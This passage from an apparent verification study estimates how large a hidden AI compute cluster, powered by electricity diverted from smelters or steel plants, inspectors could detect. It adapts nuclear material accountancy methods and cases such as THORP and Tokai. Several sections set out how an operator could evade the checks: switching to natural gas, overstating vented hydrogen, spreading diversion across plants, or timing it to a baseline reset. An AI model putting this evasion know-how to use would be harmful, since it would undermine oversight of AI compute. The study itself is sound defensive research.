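At that rate, a plant making 1 million tonnes a year would average 400 MW. If it gave up 100 MW and cut its output in proportion, it would lose 250,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter of its steel. That should be easier to notice than the reference smelter's loss of 12.5%. But hydrogen is a separate product that the plant can use in other ways, which complicates detection.

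A steel plant that runs on hydrogen can store hydrogen, iron and electricity, so its power demand can change for hours at a time without a matching change in steel output. Ji and colleagues simulated a day at a plant with hydrogen tanks, a silo for cold iron, batteries and a unit that makes methanol from hydrogen and captured carbon dioxide. By changing when each part ran and when the plant traded electricity, they shifted its demand on the grid by an average of 178 MW while still meeting its orders for iron and steel. Unlike an aluminum potline, the electrolyzers contain no molten metal that could freeze when the operator turns them down.

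Hydrogen storage would not explain a diversion that lasted all year. The 876,000 MWh that a 100 MW cluster uses in a year would make about 17,500 tonnes of hydrogen, roughly a third of what the plant needs for its iron. The operator might claim that it sold this hydrogen, but an inspector could look for the buyer. The operator might instead claim that it turned the hydrogen into methanol. *Optimal sizing of a hydrogen-based direct reduced iron-electric arc furnace system* (2026) also includes methanol production in its plant design. To account for all 17,500 tonnes this way, the operator would have to falsely report making about 93,000 tonnes of methanol.

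Vented hydrogen is harder to check because there is no buyer or stored gas to check the claim against. An operator could not credibly claim to have vented a third of the plant's hydrogen, but it might get away with overstating its losses by 3% of the plant's hydrogen, which would hide about 9 MW of diverted electricity.

Natural gas may be the best way to hide the diversion. Most plants that make reduced iron use gas instead of hydrogen, and a plant equipped for both could switch to gas without losing output. To free 100 MW of electrolyzer power, it would have to make about 324,000 tonnes of iron a year with gas. At Fruehan and colleagues' minimum of roughly 8.4 GJ/t, that would take at least 2.7 million GJ of gas a year. A pipeline meter should show that much gas, and the plant would emit more carbon dioxide, but its steel output would look normal.

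Few plants of this kind exist yet. The best-known European project, Stegra's plant at Boden in northern Sweden, is under construction. It would make 2.5 million tonnes a year in its first phase with more than 700 MW of electrolyzers, according to Argus Media's *Stegra closes €1.4bn funding for low-carbon steel plant* (2026). Running constantly, 700 MW of electrolyzers would use about 2.45 MWh per tonne of steel. At 50 kWh per kilogram of hydrogen, they would make enough for about 2.3 million tonnes of iron, so the plant would probably need some scrap or slightly more electrolyzer capacity to reach 2.5 million tonnes.

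Stegra had aimed to start in 2027. In April it expected to complete the mill within 18 to 24 months, though TerraDaily reported that it would not give a date for the start of production. Argus Media reported in June that the timeline was under review. Stegra closed a €1.4 billion financing round that month, but by the end of September it had found that it needed more money. *Stegra seeks additional capital, appoints new ceo* (Haas, 2026) attributes the higher costs mainly to restarting work after a long slowdown, and to inflation. Cedar News' *Källor* (2026), relaying a report by the Swedish broadcaster SVT, puts the shortfall at $2 billion or more. *Sweden to review potential additional government support for Stegra* (Silva, 2026) reports that the Swedish government's financial adviser began reviewing the company on November 27.

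Thyssenkrupp has a similar problem in Germany. Colliander (2026), in *Miljardsmäll för grönt stål*, reports that the company is renegotiating the funding for its €3 billion plant in Duisburg because the terms required green hydrogen, which has become unrealistic. For now, hydrogen steel plants therefore offer few places to hide a cluster. But a delayed plant would complicate output accounting, because it might have a large grid connection well before it produces any steel.

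### Steel compared with aluminum

The table compares the example plants. The last column roughly estimates how much power each plant could divert without its ratio of electricity to output looking unusual to an inspector who knows only those two figures.

| Route | Annual output | Average power | Power that output leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum smelter | 500,000 t | 799 MW | About 20 MW |
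| Hydrogen steel, no natural gas | 1 million t | 400 MW | About 36 MW |
| Blast-furnace works | 5 million t | 166 MW from its own gas | Potentially all of it |
| Arc furnace | 1 million t | 51 MW | About 27 MW |

The aluminum figure is the range that covers about 70% of Chinese smelting capacity. The arc furnace figure is the difference between charging hot and cold reduced iron, and the hydrogen figure adds a 3% hydrogen loss to that difference. The three figures are not equally reliable, and a plant could fall outside any of them.

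Aluminum smelters have the most available power, followed by hydrogen-based steel plants, blast furnace plants and arc furnace plants, although the order depends on plant size. For example, a hydrogen-based plant making 2.5 million tonnes a year at 3.5 MWh/t would average about 1,000 MW, more than the reference smelter.

Output is the best guide to electricity use at the aluminum smelter, where the uncertainty is under 3% of the load. The uncertainty is about 9% at the hydrogen plant, if the inspector can rule out natural gas, and about half the load at the arc furnace. At the blast-furnace works, output is almost no guide to electricity use. Steel production figures also have gaps, such as unreported Chinese output.

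The check therefore works best at aluminum smelters, which also have the most power to divert. But a government that expected inspectors to use this check could put its AI cluster at a blast-furnace steelworks instead, where an inspector would learn more from a meter on the power station than from steel output.

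## How nuclear material accountancy detects missing material

An inspector who finds unexplained electricity at a smelter has to decide whether the gap is too large to be an ordinary error in the figures. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with uranium and plutonium, and have a standard method for handling it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that countries are not using their material for weapons, explains the method in its *Safeguards Glossary*.

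### The material balance

Inspectors first divide a plant into material balance areas. The UK government's *Draft Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2018) define one as an area where it is possible to determine how much nuclear material each transfer brings in or takes out and, when necessary, how much is inside. THORP, an English plant that dissolved used reactor fuel in acid and separated out the uranium and plutonium, had separate material balance areas for fuel storage, dissolving and chemical separation, according to Burrows, Phillips and Milliken's *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (2006).

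The operator records everything that enters and leaves each area. From time to time it also stops the process and measures what is there, which is known as taking a physical inventory. THORP did this at least every six months. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is the amount that should be there according to the books minus the amount measured:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

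Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg and sends out 7,950 kg. It should then hold 550 kg. If the operator measures only 530 kg, the MUF is 20 kg. A negative MUF means the operator measured more than expected.

When inspectors can count the material as separate items, such as fuel assemblies, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation. Plants that handle powders and liquids almost never get zero. Their scales and laboratory analyses have errors, powder sticks to the equipment, and some plutonium leaves in waste that is hard to measure. Plutonium-241 also decays, with half of it turning into americium in about 14 years, so the operator has to subtract that loss from the books.

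### From measurement errors to an alarm

All four terms in the balance have errors, and together these determine how far from zero the MUF is likely to be when nothing is missing. The usual measure is the standard deviation, σ. If the errors are independent, their squares add up:

σ(MUF) = √(σ²(opening) + σ²(additions) + σ²(removals) + σ²(closing))

The operator in the example might measure additions and removals to within 0.7% each, or about 56 kg, and the two stocks to within 1%, or about 5 kg each. The formula then gives a combined error of about 80 kg, less than the 122 kg sum of the four errors, because errors in different measurements partly cancel. A MUF of 20 kg would therefore be within the expected measurement error.

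Measuring material in many batches averages out random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose the 8,000 kg arrives in 400 batches of 20 kg, and the operator measures each batch with a random error of 1%, or about 0.2 kg. Most of these errors cancel, so the total is uncertain by only 0.2 × √400 = 4 kg. But if the scale reads 1% low every time, the errors add up and the total is 80 kg too low. Operators look for such systematic errors by measuring standards of known weight and composition, but they can rarely remove the errors completely.

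Once inspectors know σ, they can choose how large a MUF should raise an alarm. A lower alarm level catches smaller diversions but raises more false alarms. Suppose they accept a false alarm in 5% of the periods when nothing is missing. The average MUF in those periods is zero, and 5% of results in a normal distribution lie more than 1.645σ above the average, so the alarm level is 1.645σ.

A diversion of exactly 1.645σ would set off this alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to lower the MUF as to raise it. To catch a diversion 95% of the time, the average MUF has to be another 1.645σ above the alarm level. The detection threshold is therefore

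1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ.

This is the source of the rule that a diversion must be about 3.3 standard deviations to be reliably detectable.

### Miller's critique

The IAEA compares what it can detect with the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for losses in manufacturing. The agency also publishes the uncertainty it expects when an operator closes a material balance. At a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel, the expected standard deviation for plutonium is 1%.

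At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1% is 80 kg. The detection threshold for an annual balance is then 3.29 × 80 = 263 kg, or about 33 significant quantities. If someone took one significant quantity (8 kg) in a year, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5% to about 6%.

Marvin Miller of MIT made this argument in 1990, in a paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington. Lyman (2005) recounts it in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* and asks whether it still held. Miller's example was Japan's Rokkasho plant, designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. Used fuel is roughly 1% plutonium, so the plant would handle close to 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. Miller calculated a detection threshold of 246 kg of plutonium.

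A diversion of 246 kg would have a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. The alarm would sound when half that amount appeared to be missing, and it would mean only that measurement error was an unlikely explanation. Lyman describes the 246 kg less precisely, as the amount that would have to be missing before anyone could be 95% certain of a diversion.

Lyman argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms, as airports did after the September 11, 2001 attacks. The table shows how much this would help at the 8-tonne plant.

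| False-alarm rate | Alarm level | Smallest diversion caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 186 kg | 318 kg |
| 5% | 132 kg | 263 kg |
| 20% | 67 kg | 199 kg |
| 50% | 0 kg | 132 kg |

Even if inspectors investigated every positive MUF, which would mean a false alarm every other year, the detection threshold would still be more than 16 significant quantities. To detect a loss of 8 kg with the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 95% detection probability, the operator would have to cut σ to 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the plutonium it handled.

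The IAEA once acknowledged the difficulty by setting a looser goal based on what accountancy could detect at each plant. Lyman reports that the goal was missing from the criteria the agency issued in 1991, and suspects that the omission helped hide how poor the method was. The evidence that measurements had not improved is weaker. Lyman points out that the expected uncertainty was still 1% in 2001, and the agency's 2022 glossary gives the same number. However, the agency set these values in the 1970s as a standard that plants should be able to reach, so they do not track the best current performance. It regularly updates its separate targets for individual measurements, as in *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022).

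Measurements would have to be far better to change the conclusion. If the 8-tonne plant had a standard deviation of 0.45% instead of 1%, its annual threshold would still be 118 kg, or about 15 significant quantities.

### Plutonium stuck in the equipment at Tokai

A large amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) does not show where the material went. The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai, Japan, made reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides. Soon after the plant started operating in 1988, its operator, PNC, noticed that an unusual amount of powder remained in the equipment after staff had emptied it for an inventory. PNC and specialists from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, designed an instrument to measure this powder without opening the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handled the plutonium.

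By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg, more than eight significant quantities. Lyman reports that the new instrument had an overall uncertainty of about 15%, or about 10 kg on a total of 69 kg. So even if all the missing plutonium seemed to be in the glove boxes, inspectors could not rule out that someone had taken 8 kg. The IAEA asked PNC to cut the boxes open, take out the powder and analyze samples in a laboratory, but PNC resisted.

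The Nuclear Control Institute made the dispute public in 1994. On May 10, Japanese officials confirmed that the plutonium had collected as dust in 17 glove boxes, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). A PNC spokesman said, "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line." The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy* quoted Dr. Takagi, who thought a diversion unlikely but warned that other countries might suspect one if the IAEA could not determine exactly where the plutonium was.

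PNC then agreed to shut the plant and recover the powder. It spent $100 million removing and cleaning the old glove boxes and installing new ones, and in November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg. The discrepancy almost certainly had an innocent explanation, but confirming this took more than two years and required rebuilding part of the plant. Even then, the remaining discrepancy could have been larger than a significant quantity.

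In January 2003 Japan disclosed another discrepancy, this one at the Tokai reprocessing plant. Since 1977 the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the incoming fuel should have contained, a shortfall of nearly 3%. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal tubes that had held the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, since plutonium in waste is hard to measure and the original content of the fuel was an estimate.

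### The leak at THORP

At THORP the material really had left the process, through a leak rather than theft. To check incoming fuel, staff first calculated from the reactor's records how much uranium and plutonium it should contain, then dissolved the fuel and measured the solution in a tank hung from scales. The gap between the two figures, which inspectors call a shipper-receiver difference, normally stayed within ±0.45%, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, which summarized the operator's inquiry into the leak.

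A pipe leading into one of the weighing tanks may have begun to crack as early as July 2004, and it broke around January 15, 2005. The table shows what the accounts recorded for the three batches of fuel that passed through the pipe.

| Fuel processed | Shortfall | Date of result |
|---|---|---|
| July to August 2004 | 0.59% at first, 3.9% in the final calculation | August 2004 and April 13, 2005 |
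| September 2004 to January 2005 | 3% | March 17, 2005 |
| January 31 to February 25, 2005 | 9% | April 14, 2005 |

The first result was only slightly outside the normal range, so staff did not pursue it. In March an independent check confirmed the 3% shortfall. The safeguards staff still suspected a mistake in a complicated calculation, partly because early figures for the next batch looked normal, and the plant kept running. After the April results, managers ordered a camera inspection, which on April 20 showed a pool of radioactive liquid on the floor of a sealed concrete cell.

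About 83 cubic meters of liquid had leaked. Estimates of its contents range from 19 to 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 to 190 kg of plutonium (20 to 24 significant quantities). The operator later recovered the liquid, and none of it had reached the environment.

The accounts revealed the leak after the instruments meant to detect it had failed. The level gauge in the cell had stuck, and nobody acted on floor-drain samples that contained uranium. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) attributes this largely to a belief that a new, well-built plant would not leak. Because of that belief, staff doubted the accounts when they showed material missing. Inspectors at a smelter could make the same mistake if they assumed that a faulty meter caused every gap between electricity use and metal output.

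But the accounts were slow. Livens and Bodel note in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* that the calculations could take over a month after a batch ended, and that they were meant to meet nonproliferation commitments rather than to monitor the plant. The leak at THORP went undiscovered for at least eight months, even though nobody was trying to hide the loss. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of plutonium within one month if it has been separated, and within three months if it is still in used fuel.

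The weighing system also contributed to the accident. The tanks hung freely so that staff could weigh them accurately, and they swung when jets stirred the liquid inside. Burrows and colleagues explain that from 1996 operators stirred the tanks for longer and when they were only partly full, to see whether this improved the measurements. The extra movement eventually broke the pipe through metal fatigue.

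### More frequent balances

One reply to Miller's critique is to close the balance more often, so that less material passes through in each period and the errors are smaller. At the 8-tonne plant, about 154 kg of plutonium passes through in a week. A 1% error is 1.5 kg, which gives a detection threshold of about 5 kg, less than a significant quantity. With 52 tests a year, a 5% false-alarm rate per test would produce two or three false alarms. If inspectors raised the alarm level enough to keep the chance of any false alarm during the year at 5%, the detection threshold would still be only about 7.3 kg. Miller accepted that weekly balances could in principle catch a sudden diversion of 8 kg.

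The stock is difficult to measure. Lyman reports that a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so an operator cannot do one weekly and still run the plant. The operator must instead estimate how much plutonium is in the tanks and pipes while the process continues, which is called near-real-time accountancy. The errors in these estimates do not shrink when the period gets shorter. If the plant holds 500 kg and the operator can measure it to 1%, each weekly balance includes two stock errors of 5 kg, and the threshold rises from 5 kg to about 24 kg.

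Slow diversions are harder to detect. Taking 8 kg over a year means removing about 150 grams a week, far too little to show up in a weekly balance. Inspectors can add up successive balances to get a cumulative MUF. Since each week's closing stock is the next week's opening stock, the intermediate stock errors cancel and only the first and last remain. The rest of the error comes from the flow measurements. If their errors were independent from week to week, the yearly total would have a standard deviation of about 11 kg, and the threshold would be 36 kg before counting the stock errors. If the errors came from a scale that read wrongly all year, the standard deviation would be 80 kg again, and weekly balances would be no improvement. A real plant would have some of both kinds of error.

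Sequential tests are designed to find slow losses without waiting for the end of the year. They judge each new balance together with the earlier ones. A simple version keeps a running score:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + latest MUF − allowance)

The allowance is a small fixed amount, say 0.5 kg a week. When nothing is missing, the score usually falls back towards zero. If someone takes 1 kg every week, the score rises by 0.5 kg a week on average until it reaches the alarm level. A large theft would trigger the alarm at once. The IAEA similarly looks for trends in MUF over time as well as single large values. But a scale with a constant error can raise the score just as steady theft does, so sequential tests detect losses sooner but still need accurate calibration.

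The record at THORP gives some reason for caution. In 2001, officials from the operator and from Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, described near-real-time accountancy there as "fully operational". Four years later, the operator said in its review of the leak that its accounting system was not designed to track material in near real time. Lyman calls the earlier claim a bluff. Euratom had its own access to process data, but Lyman found no sign that it had noticed the leak any sooner.

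### Seals, cameras and inspections

The other main reply is that inspectors use seals and cameras as well as material unaccounted for (MUF). They seal containers and equipment, and if a seal is intact when they return, they do not have to measure the contents again. At reactors that run for more than a year without refueling, for example, they can leave the fuel in a sealed core and check it when the operator next opens the reactor. Cameras record any movement of material between visits. These methods could reveal the removal of 8 kg even where the material balance could not.

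Inspections are also the main defense against false records. The IAEA distinguishes two ways to hide a theft from the balance. In the first, which it calls diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for), the thief lets the loss show in the accounts and hopes it looks like measurement error. In the second, the thief keeps the missing material on the books. The operator's MUF then looks normal, as the smelter's ratio did when the smelter overstated its metal output, and inspectors can discover the loss only by measuring the material themselves.

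They do not have to measure everything. For a store of N similar containers, the agency's formula for the number to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where D is the number of containers a thief would have to empty and β is the accepted chance of missing all of them. Suppose a store has 1,000 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each. A thief could get 8 kg by emptying four. To have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the four, inspectors would have to check 528 containers. If the thief took a little from each of many containers instead, inspectors would need to check fewer of them, but with much more accurate instruments.

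An operator can also exaggerate legitimate losses, for example by claiming that more plutonium went into waste than did. The agency calls unverified entries of this kind "MUF tuners" because an operator can use them to set the MUF to any value it wants. A hydrogen steel plant could do much the same by overstating how much hydrogen it vented.

How well material accountancy works depends on how much access inspectors have. At THORP, the IAEA and Euratom had a continuous presence and their own instruments. At Rokkasho, the IAEA agreed to share a laboratory with the operator, partly to save money, and Lyman worries that this makes tampering easier. The team that designed the Rokkasho system said full cooperation between the agency, the government and the operator was the most important reason for its success. Lyman objects that inspectors most need the system to work in countries that do not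 cooperate.

### Iraq and undeclared sites

A material balance covers only the places a country has declared. In 1991, inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons program in Iraq, although the IAEA had been inspecting the country's declared nuclear material for years. Better measurements at the declared sites would not have helped, because material that never entered those sites could not be missing from their accounts. Similarly, if an AI cluster had its own undeclared power station, no electricity would be missing at any smelter.

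The IAEA says the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some countries led it to look at each country's nuclear activities as a whole. Before that, it had mostly checked whether declarations were correct, meaning that the declared material was where it should be. In 1993 it began a program to improve its ability to check whether they were also complete. The program led in 1997 to a model for additional agreements that give inspectors more information and access. Countries that accept one must report on their uranium mines, for instance, and inspectors can visit locations and wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to look for traces of uranium or plutonium. Individual particles a few thousandths of a millimeter across can reveal what material people have handled there.

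Lyman notes that even the agency's director of safeguards conceded these powers would not guarantee that inspectors found every undeclared site. Lyman also thinks attention to secret sites has drawn effort away from accountancy, which remains necessary because a secret plant needs a source of material. If inspectors can detect removals from declared stocks, a government has to hide a supply of uranium as well as the plant that processes it.

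## How large a diversion the electricity balance could detect

Nuclear inspectors can reliably detect a loss only if it is at least 3.3 times the standard deviation of their material balance. The same rule gives a detection threshold for electricity diverted from a smelter, once an inspector has estimated the standard deviation of the electricity balance when nothing is being diverted.

### The error in the balance

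In symbols, the unexplained electricity is:

U = E − i × M

Here E is the electricity used, i is the expected intensity and M is the metal made. As in the nuclear balance, the squares of independent errors add up:

σ(U) = √(σ(E)² + (M × σ(i))² + (i × σ(M))²)

For the reference smelter, we assume illustrative standard deviations of 0.5% for the electricity meter, 2% for the expected intensity and 1% for the output. The table shows them in megawatts at a load of 799 MW.

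| Source of error | Assumed error | Effect on the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity meter | 0.5% | 4 MW |
| Expected intensity | 2% | 16 MW |
| Metal output | 1% | 8 MW |
| Combined | 2.3% | 18 MW |

The detection threshold is 3.29 × 18.3 = 60 MW, or 7.5% of the smelter's load. That much electricity would make about 37,700 tonnes of aluminum a year. The alarm would go off at an apparent gap of 30 MW. A 100 MW diversion would almost certainly trigger it, a 30 MW diversion would trigger it half the time, and a 10 MW diversion would trigger it 14% of the time. When nothing is missing, the alarm would still go off 5% of the time.

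Most of the error comes from the expected intensity, so the threshold depends heavily on how well the inspector knows it. A perfect meter would lower the threshold only from 60 to 59 MW.

| Error in expected intensity | Combined error | Detection threshold | H100s that would power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 MW | 29 MW | 16,000 to 19,000 |
| 1% | 12 MW | 39 MW | 22,000 to 25,000 |
| 2% | 18 MW | 60 MW | 33,000 to 39,000 |
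| 5% | 41 MW | 135 MW | 74,000 to 86,000 |

The 1% row may be realistic for Chinese smelters. If the distribution is normal, the range S&P Global reported for Chinese capacity corresponds to a standard deviation of about 165 kWh/t, or 1.2%. An inspector who knew only that a smelter was Chinese could therefore get a threshold of about 44 MW. The true spread may be wider, because plants that miss the government's standard have a reason to report that they meet it. Plants outside China vary more, so an inspector with no measurements from a plant there might be off by 5%. A 100 MW diversion would then fail to trigger the alarm about one time in five.

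The 60 MW threshold also assumes that the operator frees the power by closing cells. An operator who instead lowers the current, and keeps the cells warm by reducing heat loss, loses less metal per megawatt freed, so the apparent gap would reach 60 MW only when the real diversion was about 93 MW.

All these thresholds apply only if the operator honestly reports the plant's electricity, metal output and efficiency. Otherwise, the unexplained electricity can be zero even when electricity is being diverted, however accurate the measurements are.

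### How much computing 60 MW could support

Newer chips do more with the same power. NVIDIA specifies 40,000 of its Rubin chips for a 100 MW site, so 60 MW would run about 24,000. That allows 2.5 kW per chip for the whole site, which seems low because the chip alone is rated at 2.3 kW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. Epoch AI estimates that a site using NVIDIA's previous generation of chips needs, at peak, about 2.44 times the power of the chips themselves, once the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling are included. If Rubin sites have the same overhead, each chip needs 5.6 kW and 60 MW would run only about 11,000.

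Each Rubin chip performs up to 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second in training, nearly nine times as many as an H100. The 11,000 to 24,000 chips would therefore equal roughly 95,000 to 210,000 H100s. The advantage is smaller in 16-bit training, where Rubin runs at less than a quarter of its 8-bit speed.

Electricity diverted from a Chinese smelter might power Chinese chips instead. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s and needs 170 MW for its computing hardware. At that efficiency, and with the usual allowance for cooling, 60 MW would support 20,000 to 24,000 H100-equivalents.

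Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that other detection methods, mainly satellites, can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them. They think deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 could escape detection. A 60 MW threshold at smelters would therefore help if the hidden chips were H100s or Huawei chips, but much less if they were Rubins.

As chips become more efficient, the same amount of diverted electricity can power more computing. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the gain in energy efficiency at roughly 40% a year. At that rate, inspectors would have to lower the detection threshold from 60 to 31 MW after two years to catch the same amount of computing. With the meter and output errors assumed here, reaching 31 MW would require knowing the plant's electricity intensity almost perfectly.

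### Errors that repeat every year

Averaging several years of balances reduces only the random errors, and at a smelter the error in expected intensity is mostly systematic. If an inspector expects cells to use 14 MWh/t when they need 14.3, the balance will show the same false gap of about 17 MW every year. Using the wrong benchmark also creates a false gap. Fastmarkets' *LME WEEK 2016* (2016) quotes the International Aluminium Institute's 2015 averages as 12,875 kWh/t for China and 13,403 kWh/t for the world. These seem to cover only the direct current in the cells. An inspector who compared the world figure with the reference smelter's site meter would find 34 MW unexplained, enough to set off the alarm at a plant that was diverting nothing.

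Suppose the smelter's 2.3% error consists of a random error of 1% and a systematic error of about 2.1%, which add as squares. Averaging five years of balances would lower the threshold only from 60 to 56 MW. If the whole error were random, the same averaging would lower it to 27 MW.

### Comparing a plant with its own past

An inspector can cancel a constant error by comparing the plant's intensity with its own past instead of with an outside benchmark. If the meter has always read 1% high, it inflated the earlier years by the same proportion, so the percentage change is still correct. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* describes a similar effect in nuclear accounts. A scale with a constant error misstates the opening and closing stocks alike, so the error cancels if the two stocks are equal.

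Only the variation from year to year then matters. Assume that this is 1% at the reference smelter, including real changes in the condition of the cells. An inspector who compares one new year with the average of five earlier ones has an error of

1% × √(1 + 1/5) = 1.1%, or about 9 MW.

This lowers the threshold from 60 MW to 29 MW. With only one earlier year for comparison, it would be 37 MW.

The method fails if the diversion began before the records did. Suppose the smelter had been diverting 50 MW throughout the five baseline years. It would have made about 468,700 tonnes a year while drawing 7 TWh, an apparent intensity of 14.9 MWh/t. The inspector would accept that figure as normal for the plant, and the diversion could continue without leaving any electricity unexplained. Only an outside benchmark or a measurement at the cells could reveal it, and the benchmark might not help much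 because 14.9 MWh/t is common outside China.

An operator who knew about the check could also delay a diversion until there was a legitimate reason to change the baseline. When a smelter rebuilds its cells, the old figures no longer apply, and a diversion that starts at the same time would be included in the new baseline. To prevent this, inspectors could measure the rebuilt cells themselves before accepting a new baseline. They would also need to test any replacement meter against the old one, because the new meter would have a different systematic error.

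### Diversion spread across 20 smelters

A government could stay below the threshold by taking a little power from many plants. Suppose it diverts 30 MW from each of 20 smelters like the reference plant. Each smelter has a 50% chance of setting off an alarm, so inspectors would expect about ten alarms, compared with one if nothing were missing. They could also add up the 20 balances and test for the combined diversion of 600 MW.

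The balance can detect smaller diversions if the plants' errors are independent, because independent errors partly cancel. For 20 plants with an error of 18.3 MW each, the error in the total is 18.3 × √20 = 82 MW if the errors are independent and 18.3 × 20 = 366 MW if every plant has the same error.

| Errors at the 20 plants | Error in the total | 600 MW in standard deviations | Chance of an alarm |
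|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 82 MW | 7.3 | Nearly 100% |
| Intensity error shared, others independent | 322 MW | 1.9 | 59% |
| All shared | 366 MW | 1.6 | 50% |

The middle row describes an inspector who applies one national average intensity to all 20 plants. Adding plants would hardly help this inspector, because an error in the average affects every plant. Measuring each plant's intensity separately would be better, even if no single measurement were more accurate than the national average.

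If only one of the 20 plants is diverting electricity, the inspector can cancel the shared intensity error by comparing that plant with the other 19. The detection threshold for a single plant is then about 30 MW. The comparison works only if the plants are alike, and it fails if they all divert the same share of their power, since none would stand out.

Avenhaus and Jaech found a similar result for nuclear plants. According to a summary by Sandia National Laboratories, they showed that dividing a balance into shorter periods or smaller areas does not improve the chance of detecting a loss spread across them. The best test for such a loss adds everything together. Smaller balances help inspectors find where or when material went missing, and they are better at catching a sudden loss in one place. At the 20 smelters, for example, a 100 MW diversion from a single plant is 5.5 standard deviations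 in that plant's balance but only 1.2 in the pooled total, even with independent errors. Inspectors would therefore want to run both tests.

Pooling would not detect the most dispersed version of the scheme. Scher and Thiergart's example has 20 sites at about 6 MW each. If all were smelters, the 120 MW total would be only 1.5 standard deviations with independent errors and a third of a standard deviation with shared errors.

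### Why national totals can hide a large cluster

National statistics are easier to get than plant records, but even a small percentage of a national total is a lot of power. China made 45.02 million tonnes of aluminum in 2025, according to CleanTechnica (2026). At about 13.3 MWh/t, that took roughly 600 TWh, an average load of 68 GW. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the major manufacturers as of 2025 at once would take about 30 GW, including cooling and other overheads, which is less than half the load of China's smelters.

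One percent of the smelters' load is about 680 MW, enough to power roughly 375,000 to 440,000 H100s. Even if inspectors knew national electricity use to 0.5% and both average intensity and output to 1%, the combined error would be 1.5%, or about 1 GW. The detection threshold would then be 3.4 GW, while the largest AI site Epoch AI tracks needs only about 1.2 GW, including cooling.

Published output figures already differ by an amount of aluminum that takes about as much power to make as such a site would need. Mysteel's *IAI* (2026) reports that the International Aluminium Institute put China's 2025 output at 44.2 million tonnes, 0.8 million less than the figure in CleanTechnica. Making the extra 0.8 million tonnes in a year would take about 1.2 GW. An inspector would have to decide which figure was right before saying whether a hidden cluster of that size existed, though the discrepancy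 is not evidence that anyone diverted power.

Growth in aluminum output could also hide a cluster. CleanTechnica reports that China made 23.19 million tonnes in the first half of 2026, 3.8% more than a year earlier. The increase would have needed about 2.6 GW, so a grid operator who saw smelters drawing an extra 3 GW would have little reason to suspect that some of it was going elsewhere. An inspector also couldn't use China's nominal capacity limit of 45 million tonnes a year as an upper bound on smelters' electricity demand, because output is now running above that limit.

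China would be much easier to check with records for each plant. Its output equals that of about 90 reference smelters. If the errors in their balances were independent, the error in the total would be 174 MW and the threshold about 570 MW, a sixth of the threshold from national statistics. A large diversion at any one plant would also show up in that plant's balance.

### False alarms from 100 plants

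If inspectors tested 100 smelters once a year and accepted a 5% false-alarm rate, they would expect five false alarms a year with no cheating. If one plant were diverting 60 MW, they would expect about six alarms and would have to find the real one. The table shows the effect of raising the alarm level.

| False-alarm rate per plant | Expected false alarms a year | Alarm level | Diversion caught 95% of the time |
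|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 30 MW | 60 MW |
| 1% | 1 | 43 MW | 73 MW |
| 0.05% | 0.05, or one in 20 years | 60 MW | 90 MW |

The right level depends on what happens after an alarm. Five alarms a year might be acceptable if each led to a visit, but would be too many if each led to an accusation against a government. It also depends on how long alarms take to resolve. Lyman reports that in 2002 Euratom found an unacceptable amount of plutonium missing in the accounts of the French plant at Cadarache, and took at least two years to accept the operator's explanation. If smelter alarms took that long, inspectors who received five a year would have about ten open cases at any time.

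Systematic errors make the false alarms more predictable. If inspectors have underestimated a plant's intensity, the plant will probably set off a false alarm every year until someone corrects the estimate. After a few rounds of visits, the inspectors should have better baselines and fewer false alarms. But if they have overestimated a plant's intensity, a real diversion there could stay hidden until someone corrects that estimate.

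More frequent tests would catch short diversions. A 100 MW cluster that ran for one month would average only about 8 MW over the year, so an annual test would have a 12% chance of raising an alarm. Inspectors would almost certainly notice the cluster with monthly figures of the same percentage accuracy. But they would have to run 1,200 tests a year and, at a 5% false-alarm rate, would expect about 60 false alarms, many of them from the same few plants. Monthly figures may also be less accurate, since changes in the amount of metal left in the cells matter more over a month than over a year.

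### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The smelter's 2.3% error is within the range accepted for nuclear material. The IAEA expects operators to close a balance to within 0.2% at uranium enrichment plants, 4% at scrap stores and 25% at waste stores. The larger problem is that electricity differs from plutonium in ways that better measurements can't fix.

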